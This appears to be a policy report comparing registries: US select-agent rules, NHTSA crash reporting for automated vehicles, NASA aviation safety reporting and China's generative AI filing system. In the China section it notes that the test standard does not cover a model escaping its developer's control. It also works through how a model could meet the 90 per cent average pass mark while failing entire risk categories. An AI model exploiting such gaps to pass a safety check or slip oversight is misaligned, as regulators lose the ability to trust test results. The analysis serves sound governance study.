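In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories had anthrax, especially the strain in the letters. CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept its anthrax in a freezer since before 1997 did not have to register.

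Two laws closed this gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a dangerous pathogen without a peaceful purpose. It also barred some people from possessing select agents, including those with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries that the US government says support terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required anyone who possessed a select agent to register, and it allowed officials to inspect laboratories. As a first step, CDC (2002) told each facility to choose an official to take stock of its agents and report them by September 10 that year.

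### What registrants must do

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory must appoint a responsible official, write security and safety plans, keep a detailed inventory of its samples and record who enters the rooms where it keeps them. Everyone with access gives fingerprints to the FBI, which checks them against government records.

Since 2012 the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, have required more protection. There are now 15, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories must protect them with three physical barriers and an alarm system, and must continually assess whether staff are suitable. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must hold an intruder until they do. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) found that officials have added two agents to Tier 1 since it began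 and removed none. The government has published no criteria for removing one.

At the end of 2024 there were 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. That year officials made 196 inspections, granted 4,210 approvals for access and refused 18 people. They did not suspend or revoke any registration, but they referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation. Inspectors are fairly prompt, unlike the chemical security officials who once had a backlog of several years. In 2025 the program issued 164 inspection reports, 88 per cent of them within 30 working days.

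Officials call this registration, but it works as a licence because a laboratory needs approval before it can start work and can lose that approval later. The effects of registration on research therefore combine those of being on a list with those of guards, background checks and locked rooms.

### Counting papers per dollar

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked in published papers for signs that the rules had damaged research on anthrax and Ebola. After excluding papers the rules could not have affected, such as reviews of earlier work, they counted the papers published each year, the authors and how many were new, and the organisations whose researchers wrote together. They measured costs using two databases of federal research grants. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted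 bacterium that often causes infections in hospitals.

Papers per million dollars fell for all three after 2002, but much more for anthrax. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

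Dias and her colleagues described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But the cost per *Klebsiella* paper also rose by about 50 per cent, and select agent rules don't cover *Klebsiella*. Adjusted for that increase, the cost per paper rose to about 3.7 times its earlier level for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

Research grew on most other measures. More papers came out each year, more scientists wrote them, and more organisations took part. Work spread out across institutions, although the researchers had expected it to become concentrated in a few large ones. However, more authors entered and left the field than in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

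Collaboration between US organisations increased too. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased on Ebola but decreased on anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. The rules mainly restrict access to the dangerous forms, so it would be odd if they caused this decrease. Scientists may have become wary of anything to do with anthrax, or there may have been another cause.

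Interviews give a clearer idea of how the rules burdened researchers. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said some researchers reported that their work took twice as long because of the paperwork. They had to record precise volumes even when moving a few drops between containers in the same laboratory. Others had spent research money on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said getting access to a high-security laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998 but now took new staff six to nine months. The Army has extra rules of its own, so the registry did not cause all of that delay.

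### Why a surge of money makes the result hard to read

The new rules arrived just as the government began spending heavily on defences against bioterrorism. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases' funding for this research rose about sixfold, from $270 million in 2002 to between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion in 2003, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*.

A surge like this lowers the number of papers per dollar even if scientists work as efficiently as before. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year, and each million leads to 10 papers three years later. If funding jumps to $60 million a year, the field publishes 100 papers a year for three years and then 600 a year. Over the first six years it publishes 2,100 papers on $360 million, or about 6 per million instead of 10. Comparing anthrax with *Klebsiella* does not correct for this, because *Klebsiella*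 was not a bioterrorism priority.

The rules can also delay research. Wilkie reports in *Today's World* that Nancy Connell won approval and $3 million for an anthrax study but waited nearly three years to get the strain she needed.

The money probably also changed the kind of research scientists did. Developing a vaccine may require experiments on monkeys in a high-security laboratory, which cost far more per paper than work on bacteria in a dish. Morse adds that universities were making scientists pay more of their salaries from grants. Dias and her colleagues did not separate these costs from the cost of the rules, and they acknowledged that their data were soft.

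The surge in funding also means that the growth in papers doesn't show the rules did no harm. With six times the money, the field might have grown much more without the rules. The study shows that research on anthrax and Ebola did not collapse, but it cannot show how much useful work the rules prevented.

### Laboratories that gave up their samples

A laboratory can avoid the rules by getting rid of its samples. Some did this soon after 2001, according to KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). Microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall surveyed colleagues across the United States and documented 13 cases of scientists destroying viruses, bacteria or fungi. Imperiale said the survey could not show how common this was and might have missed some cases.

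Old samples are valuable because researchers can compare them with samples from new outbreaks, as they did with flu viruses when a pandemic strain appeared in 2009. But not every loss is due to the rules, because universities also lose collections when a professor retires or funding runs out. Morse says officials tried to find other places to keep collections that laboratories no longer wanted.

Fear of prosecution may have encouraged scientists to destroy their pathogen samples. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples that he should have destroyed.

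Since then, many institutions have left the registry. It had more than 400 at the end of 2012, according to Morse, and 230 at the end of 2024. The number of people approved for access fell by about a third over the same period. Part of the decline was unrelated to the burden, because officials shortened the list of agents around 2012 and some institutions changed their research or moved it elsewhere.

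### What scientists told Berger and colleagues

The most detailed recent account of the burden is Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*. They interviewed a limited number of researchers, safety officials, companies and public laboratories about the 2012 and 2017 rules. They did not try to estimate how common each problem was, so their findings show what kinds of harm occur but not how much harm there is.

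Many scientists stopped studying the SARS coronavirus when the government added it to the select agent list in 2012. One of them, who had worked with another select agent before, said she switched mainly to avoid the administrative work. SARS had not caused an outbreak for years, so some laboratories might have moved on anyway. But several universities that had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years were still hiring people to study tuberculosis, which needs similar containment but is not on the list. This suggests that the select agent rules, rather than the general cost of working safely with dangerous germs, discouraged the universities from hiring select agent researchers.

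Public health and veterinary laboratories were among those that gave up registration. They often test for many diseases in one shared space, so they would have had to vet almost all their staff. For Tier 1 agents, the checks can cost more than $2,000 a person. Drug companies coped better by paying specialist laboratories to do the work, and the government covered most of the extra cost through its contracts.

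Researchers do not seem to want the rules abolished. In a survey that Morse describes, 93.4 per cent of investigators said the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI checks as the most effective part of the rules. The survey could not include people who had left the field because of them, so it probably overstates support.

### The smallpox vials that no one had listed

In July 2014, government staff clearing out a storage room at a federal laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found vials of smallpox virus that had been there for decades. CDC found that some of the virus was still alive. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, were supposed to have it.

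The 2002 notification had relied on an official at each facility asking scientists what they had. The smallpox was missed because the people who had stored it were long gone and no one else knew about it, not because anyone tried to evade the rules. Even if owners report honestly, a registry cannot include samples they have forgotten, and finding them requires someone to check the freezers.

CDC has since proposed a separate form for reporting select agents that are found unexpectedly, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. The form would help officials learn from each discovery, but it would not require anyone to search for these agents.

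Counting vials can also miss the removal of a pathogen, because a scientist could take a few cells from a vial and grow a new culture without changing the inventory. Copying an AI model's weights is even easier and leaves the original intact, so a registry entry for a developer's model would not show who else has it.

### Whether laboratories became safer

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003, work with select agents in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illnesses or deaths among the public. There is no comparable figure for earlier years, when such deaths may also have been rare.

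Accidents and lapses still happen. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 88 losses, no thefts and 639 releases, a category that includes possible exposure of staff. Among 3,412 shipments, investigators confirmed only one loss, a fungus that went missing in the post. In 2015 officials discovered that Defense Department laboratories had been sending out anthrax samples that might still have been alive, because staff had not killed all the spores.

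A more basic weakness of the registry as a defence against terrorism is that an attacker may be a legitimate user. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an Army laboratory for 30 years, who would have been on any list of such users. A person with some training can also collect many select agents from nature. Wells and her colleagues point out that the government has no way to measure whether the rules reduce the risk.

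### Separating the list from the security rules

Most of the costs that Berger and colleagues describe come from security, such as alarms, vetting and restrictions on visitors. A 2010 presidential order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledged that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research". The Ebola figures also suggest that security accounts for much of the cost. Cost per paper rose less for Ebola than for anthrax, probably because scientists already worked with Ebola in the most secure laboratories, so the new rules changed less for them. The surge in funding may also have differed between the two pathogens.

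Duties to report and keep records can also discourage work. Laboratories that test samples from sick animals do not need to register if they find a select agent by chance, but they must report it within seven days. Some veterinary laboratories still stopped testing for select agents because they worried about the time involved, their liability and penalties for paperwork mistakes. Officials may therefore learn about an outbreak later than they would have without the reporting duty.

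Records can also be expensive to produce. In 2017 the programme began requiring laboratories to keep evidence that their methods for killing select agents worked. The rule did not explicitly require laboratories to repeat old experiments, but they had to do so to get the data. This cost from about $100,000 for two agents to several million dollars for larger collections, and the money came out of research budgets. Nearly a year later, several virus laboratories still had no approved method. A registry of frontier models could have the same effect if it required safety test results that a developer did not already have. A registry that required only a name, an address and a contact person would cost very little.

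## US crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has kept a registry of crashes involving cars that were driving themselves or helping a person to drive. It records events, whereas a registry of laboratories or chemical plants lists who holds a hazard. The software in these cars is a form of AI, so the scheme is a direct test of compulsory incident reporting for AI. A serious crash usually leaves a damaged car and a police report, evidence that frontier AI incidents would often lack.

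### Who reports, and which crashes

An existing statute lets NHTSA order "any person to file reports", and on June 29, 2021 the agency served its Standing General Order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list had 106 names in 2026, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of chips and software. Only companies on the list have to report, so NHTSA has to notice new companies and add them.

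The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A "Level 2" driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over.

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so it can't leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a person outside a car, such as a cyclist. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed away. Companies must report less serious self-driving crashes by the 15th of the next month.

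The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if its only source is an unproven allegation in a lawsuit or a news article. NHTSA also defined a crash broadly so that companies would not have to judge what counts. The incident definitions in New York's and California's frontier AI laws leave more to companies' judgment. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

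NHTSA receives the full reports and publishes them every month. Companies can ask it to withhold three items from the public as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA relaxed the rules from June 16, 2025.

| | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that kills someone or sends someone to hospital | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update if there is news |
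| Driver assistance crash in which the only trigger is a towed car | Report within five days | No report |
| Minor self-driving crash | Report every one | Report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Crash involving several listed companies | Each company reports | One reports, unless another knows something different |
| Month with no crashes | Report that there were none | No report |

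According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the new rules, down from 31,319. At its wage estimates, those hours would cost about $2.4 million for 9,574 reports, or roughly $250 each, which is trivial compared with the cost of developing a self-driving car.

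When every company had to file every month, a missing report was a sign that something had gone wrong. Now that companies no longer file empty monthly reports, a missing report can mean either that a company had no crashes or that its reporting has broken down. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version did little about underreporting.

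In 2026 NHTSA had to ask the White House budget office to renew its permission to collect the reports, because US agencies need such approval for any large questionnaire. Most of the 14 public comments supported the order, but many asked for changes. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2026), published in May, kept the rules unchanged. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, independent checks of what companies file, or figures for miles driven. The current order lasts only until April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would protect it from the kind of expiry that ended the chemical security programme.

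### Why the safer firm can file more reports

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Some cars send data to the maker within moments of an air bag inflating. Others record little and send nothing, so the maker may never learn of a crash unless the owner complains and mentions that the automated driving system was on. NHTSA therefore warns on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the reports are not a representative sample of crashes.

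Companies also do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 100 million | 10 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting rules | 200 | 40 |
| Share of those crashes the firm learns about | 95% | 50% |
| Reports filed | 190 | 20 |
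| Reports per million miles | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Firm A files more than nine times as many reports as firm B, but its cars crash half as often per mile. Dividing reports by miles driven makes the two firms look equal, because firm B misses half its crashes. A fair comparison would also have to account for where the cars drive, since a mile on a motorway is usually safer than a mile in a city.

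Tesla resembles firm A in some ways. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, says Tesla files about 85 per cent of all driver assistance reports, and he thinks its customers probably drive more miles with such systems than any other company's. The number of crash reports it files each month keeps reaching new highs, but growing use could explain that even if the cars were getting safer.

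NHTSA responds that the order exists to warn it of possible defects, and that it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That is reasonable for the agency, but the public may use the figures to make comparisons that the data cannot support.

The rules may also favor manufacturers that collect little crash data, because those with better crash detection have more to report and look worse in the published data. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) asked the agency to make sure that no serious crash goes unreported because of how a manufacturer gets its vehicle data. A registry of frontier AI incidents would have the same problem if developers that monitored their models closely had to report far more than those that did not.

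### Duplicates and blacked-out accounts

Before the 2025 amendment, a carmaker, a software supplier and a fleet operator might all report the same crash. NHTSA tries to link such reports with a shared number, but a missing or mistyped vehicle number can break the link. Companies have also mistakenly filed driver assistance crashes as self-driving ones, and vice versa. Simply counting rows in the older files will therefore give the wrong total.

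Lambert, a journalist at the electric vehicle site Electrek, found that Tesla withholds the written account of the crash in 99.9 per cent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Most driver assistance reports come from Tesla, so the public cannot read what happened in most of these crashes.

The published reports still give the city, month, model, speed before the crash and time of day. Lambert matches these details with local news stories about fatal accidents. Many of those stories did not mention that Autopilot or Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving was on. The method works for deaths, which newspapers usually cover, but it would miss most crashes that caused only injuries.

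### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA says the driver assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. For example, it listed individual crash reports by number in its inquiry into Tesla cars that broke traffic rules, mostly at intersections. The lawyers Walters and Watkins (2023) write in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that the data had also led to several voluntary recalls by April 2023.

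In a recent case, a recall followed an investigation within four months. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a self-driving car company, after 16 crashes in Texas. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles for a software update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The crash-reporting order names Avride, so NHTSA probably learned of at least some of the crashes from the company's own reports. Avride replied that its crashes per mile had steadily fallen. Outsiders can't check this because the registry doesn't include mileage.

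It is often unclear how much the registry contributed to an NHTSA investigation, because the agency also uses police reports, news stories and complaints from owners. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into openpilot, driver assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to cars made by other companies. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the cars had all run into stopped vehicles. NHTSA's crash reporting order names comma.ai, but three deaths would probably have drawn the agency's attention without the registry.

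No study shows how many crashes the order prevented. It took effect nationwide at once, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. Cruise had video of this, but its first report to NHTSA described the collision and left out the dragging.

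California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

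The fines were small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions of dollars. Losing the permits did far more damage, and the power to withdraw them came from California's licensing of driverless cars, not from NHTSA's registry. Officials could uncover the omission because the crash happened on a public street, with a victim, witnesses and a recording.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after noticing that the company had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

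The next month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed 123 such reports. NHTSA asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, whether faulty communication parts in the cars had delayed the data, and how Tesla would know if its reporting system stopped working. It also asked about a potentially more serious problem, having received information that customers had told Tesla about crashes the company might never have reported.

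NHTSA could spot the late reports in its own records, because each one gives the month of the crash, but it needed outside information to suspect that others were missing. If each of the 123 reports counted as a separate violation, daily fines would reach the $139 million maximum after about 41 days. Whether the threat of such fines makes companies report sooner depends on whether NHTSA imposes them. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was about 1 per cent of that maximum.

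### Voluntary reporting in aviation

US aviation also collects voluntary reports. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground, but the warning did not reach the pilots who crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

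Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report any hazard or mistake to NASA. NASA removes identifying details, publishes the reports in a searchable database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

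Voluntary aviation safety reports include near misses, which NHTSA decided not to collect, and people who do not fear punishment have more reason to explain why something went wrong. However, the figures cannot show how common a hazard is because nobody has to report, and the FAA cannot use the reports to pursue a particular airline. NHTSA's order requires companies to report serious crashes they would rather keep quiet, and it gives officials a legal basis to punish omissions. But a company's lawyers and managers control what goes into its reports, and fear of lawsuits gives them a reason to say as little as possible.

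Aviation combines voluntary reports with a requirement that airlines notify federal investigators of accidents. Cruise's case suggests that a similar voluntary channel for employees could add information to companies' compulsory reports. Lawyers hired to review Cruise's conduct found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day.

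## China's registries of algorithms and generative AI services

In China, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot must first file details of it with the government, and officials test the model before it goes online. China therefore already has a compulsory registry of general-purpose AI services, although the registry's main purpose is to control the content these services produce.

### Two layers of filing

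China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs both registries. The first covers algorithms. Since March 2022 companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, posts and products that people see online. In January 2023 further rules extended this requirement to software that generates text, images, sound or video.

The second layer grew out of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023 and are available in English in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and to file under the first layer's 2022 rules, but in practice the CAC set up a separate and much harder procedure.

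*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes the filing procedure, based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers conducted between April and June 2024. Sources described the algorithm filing as largely a formality. A company usually completes it first, then files the generative AI service itself if the public will use it.

Both layers apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the rules do not define. Pi, Li and Singh conclude in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) that it covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, including services developed abroad. An app that only connects to a model already on file needs a simpler registration with the local office.

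### What a company files

To file an algorithm, a company submits its business licence on the CAC's website and names the employee responsible for the algorithm. It describes the algorithm and the product, including the number of monthly users and any protections for children. It also uploads its own assessment of the algorithm's security. Pi and colleagues found seven templates for this assessment, each written for one type of algorithm. For example, companies with recommendation systems must address bias and manipulation, and those with generative AI must address national security and misinformation.

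For a generative AI service, the company must also submit its user agreement, its instructions to the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The tests follow a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice. None of the 31 specifically covers a model helping someone build a weapon or break into computers, or escaping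 its developer's control.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions designed to produce risky answers | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
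| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing by making its chatbot decline every political question. The questions the chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history and national heroes.

The 90 per cent mark is an average, so a model can reach it while failing one subject completely. The bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, which is 2.5 per cent of a bank of 2,000. A model that gave unacceptable answers to every question on three of these risks would still score about 92.5 per cent if it answered the rest acceptably.

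Companies write the questions themselves, and Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. CSET is unsure whether officials can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. In an earlier review, CSET (2025) found that the government often published such standards months after adopting them.

### Why this filing works as a licence

Besides running its own tests, the company must, according to Bit Wise, give the provincial CAC office accounts for testing the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other organisations. Sources disagreed on whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward documents to the national office, and practice may differ between provinces. All the insiders agreed that officials care most about the content a model produces.

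If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. No company formally fails, but one can go a long time without completing its filing. The CAC publishes only completed filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

The written rules look much lighter. The 2022 rules let companies file up to ten working days after launch. An April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before serving the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version limits the assessment to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and Article 17 does not require it before launch. The change fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) account of a period from 2022 to early 2025 when China loosened restrictions to help its economy grow.

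Scholars disagree about whether registration works like licensing in practice. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' view that many companies now only had to register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan, because the CAC can keep a service offline if it dislikes the model's answers. The lawyers Zhang cited may have seen a different stage of a procedure that kept changing.

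Officials, rather than legislators, made this change. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." People who prefer an AI registry to licensing would need a law that says what officials may do with an incomplete or worrying entry, because officials who can delay acceptance indefinitely can block an entry without an explicit power to refuse it.

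### How fast the registry has grown

The latest official count comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice published on November 20. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting the 2025 additions gives the 2024 figures.

| Total at the end of | Generative AI services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
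|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The algorithm register is longer. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, and nearly 88 per cent of the entries were for generative AI. Some products appear in both registers, so adding the totals would count them twice.

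The growth in filings partly reflects local government rewards. Qian found in *China's AI Landscape* that dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. One Shanghai district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Local governments cite the totals as a sign of success. For example, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) announced that the city had over 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the country's total.

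These payments give companies a reason to come forward that Canadian and American gun owners never had, so they probably improve coverage. They also reward companies for filing products that add little. Qian warns against treating the numbers as a measure of innovation.

### What outsiders can see

The CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found that the public entries contained almost no useful detail. For example, the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site, described an easily guessed formula that added up searches, discussion and sharing and multiplied the total by a measure of interaction.

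Sheehan and Du learned what companies had to file from screenshots in the algorithm registry's user manual. Companies had to name each dataset they used to train an algorithm, give its source and state whether the algorithm used personal or biometric information. They also had to upload the security assessment, which the public cannot read. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials received the algorithms' code, although some observers had assumed they did.

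Officials may not understand everything they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Four years later, Pi and colleagues still could not tell whether officials could verify the technical details in the filings.

Registry entries with little detail can still be informative in large numbers. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the CAC's lists from both layers and found 3,739 generative AI tools in April 2025. State-affiliated organisations had registered about 22 per cent of them and foreign companies 0.5 per cent. Researchers had to build such datasets by hand because the CAC releases its lists as Word documents that can't be searched together. They also had to trace subsidiaries to total the entries of each corporate group.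 Pi and colleagues counted each registered organisation separately and put Tencent first with 33 entries, while Trivium grouped affiliated companies and found 66 for Alibaba and 52 for Tencent.

The registry is a poor guide to which models exist. Qian found that it lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and that almost no developers refile when they update a model. Pi and colleagues found that DeepSeek first appeared in the registry in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous, but outsiders could not have foreseen that release from the entry.

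Companies must report changes to their filings within ten working days, but the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists a change to only one of the more than 1,100 services already on file. Either companies rarely change anything that the CAC wants reported, or they do not report it. Under the national standard, companies should repeat their safety assessments after important updates, but they do this in-house.

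Publishing more does not keep entries up to date. In the UK, central government departments must publish details of the algorithmic tools they use in a searchable register, but nobody checks the entries and there is no penalty for leaving one out. Pi and colleagues looked at the entry for a police tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse. According to the entry, an impact assessment would be done before the tool came into use. By 2025 the police had put the tool on hold, but nobody had added the assessment or the pause to the entry.

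### Enforcement against unregistered services

A company that doesn't file risks fines and the removal of its service, and in extreme cases the people responsible can face criminal charges. App stores do much of the routine checking. Pi and colleagues report that some stores have removed unregistered apps on regulators' instructions and now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new one. A company may therefore need its number before launch even when the law lets it file the algorithm afterwards. The stores' role resembles Hadfield's proposal that buyers check whether a model is registered, except that a few stores check on behalf of millions of users. Live generative AI apps must also display the name and number of the model they use, so users and competitors can check them.

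In 2026 the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI apps dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The product total does not separate unregistered products from those that broke other rules. It is more than six times the 2,200 services and apps on the second layer's lists in October, which suggests many products were never listed, though the CAC may count products differently in a campaign. There is no independent survey of AI services against which to measure the registry's coverage.

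Pi and colleagues chose not to assess whether the registry works, and no study appears to have measured its effect on harm. The rules took effect across China at once, so researchers have no comparison group, which is also true of the US crash reports. The pass marks and the campaign's totals show what officials require and remove, but not whether fewer people were deceived, defamed or otherwise hurt.

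### Delay and burden for developers

Qian puts the usual time from filing to registration at two to five months, with wide variation. Filings rose after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the new models did not appear in the registry until about six months later, because developers had to finish them before the review could begin.

According to Bit Wise, the news site 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had completed a filing. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public, so the CAC was not necessarily blocking the other 55 per cent.

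The CAC struggled with the workload. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models, and in August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to simplify filings and cut companies' costs. The lighter registration for apps spares many small companies the full review. Bit Wise suggests that others may respond to the burden by selling to businesses instead of the public or by launching abroad first.

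The months of review seem to delay mainly a company's first launch. Since the registry does not track versions, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could release one model after another in 2025 under their existing entries. This keeps the burden on established developers low and helps explain how they can release models quickly despite the long review. It also means that the most capable version of a model may never get the review that the first version did. Nobody has counted the services that companies gave up because of the rules.

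### Models used in-house or released as open weights

The duty to file begins when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the interim measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service, so a laboratory could train a very powerful model and use it for its own research without filing it. Qian notes that military research and Chinese companies' overseas services also fall outside the registry. New York's law can apply to a developer before it has launched anything.

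The rules are less clear about open weights. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer services, including through a programming interface, and posting a model's weights for anyone to download does not obviously fit that definition. A company that downloads the weights and runs the model for the Chinese public does have to file, and Qian's data include such cases. The registry does not record anyone who runs the same model on their own computer or for customers in another country.

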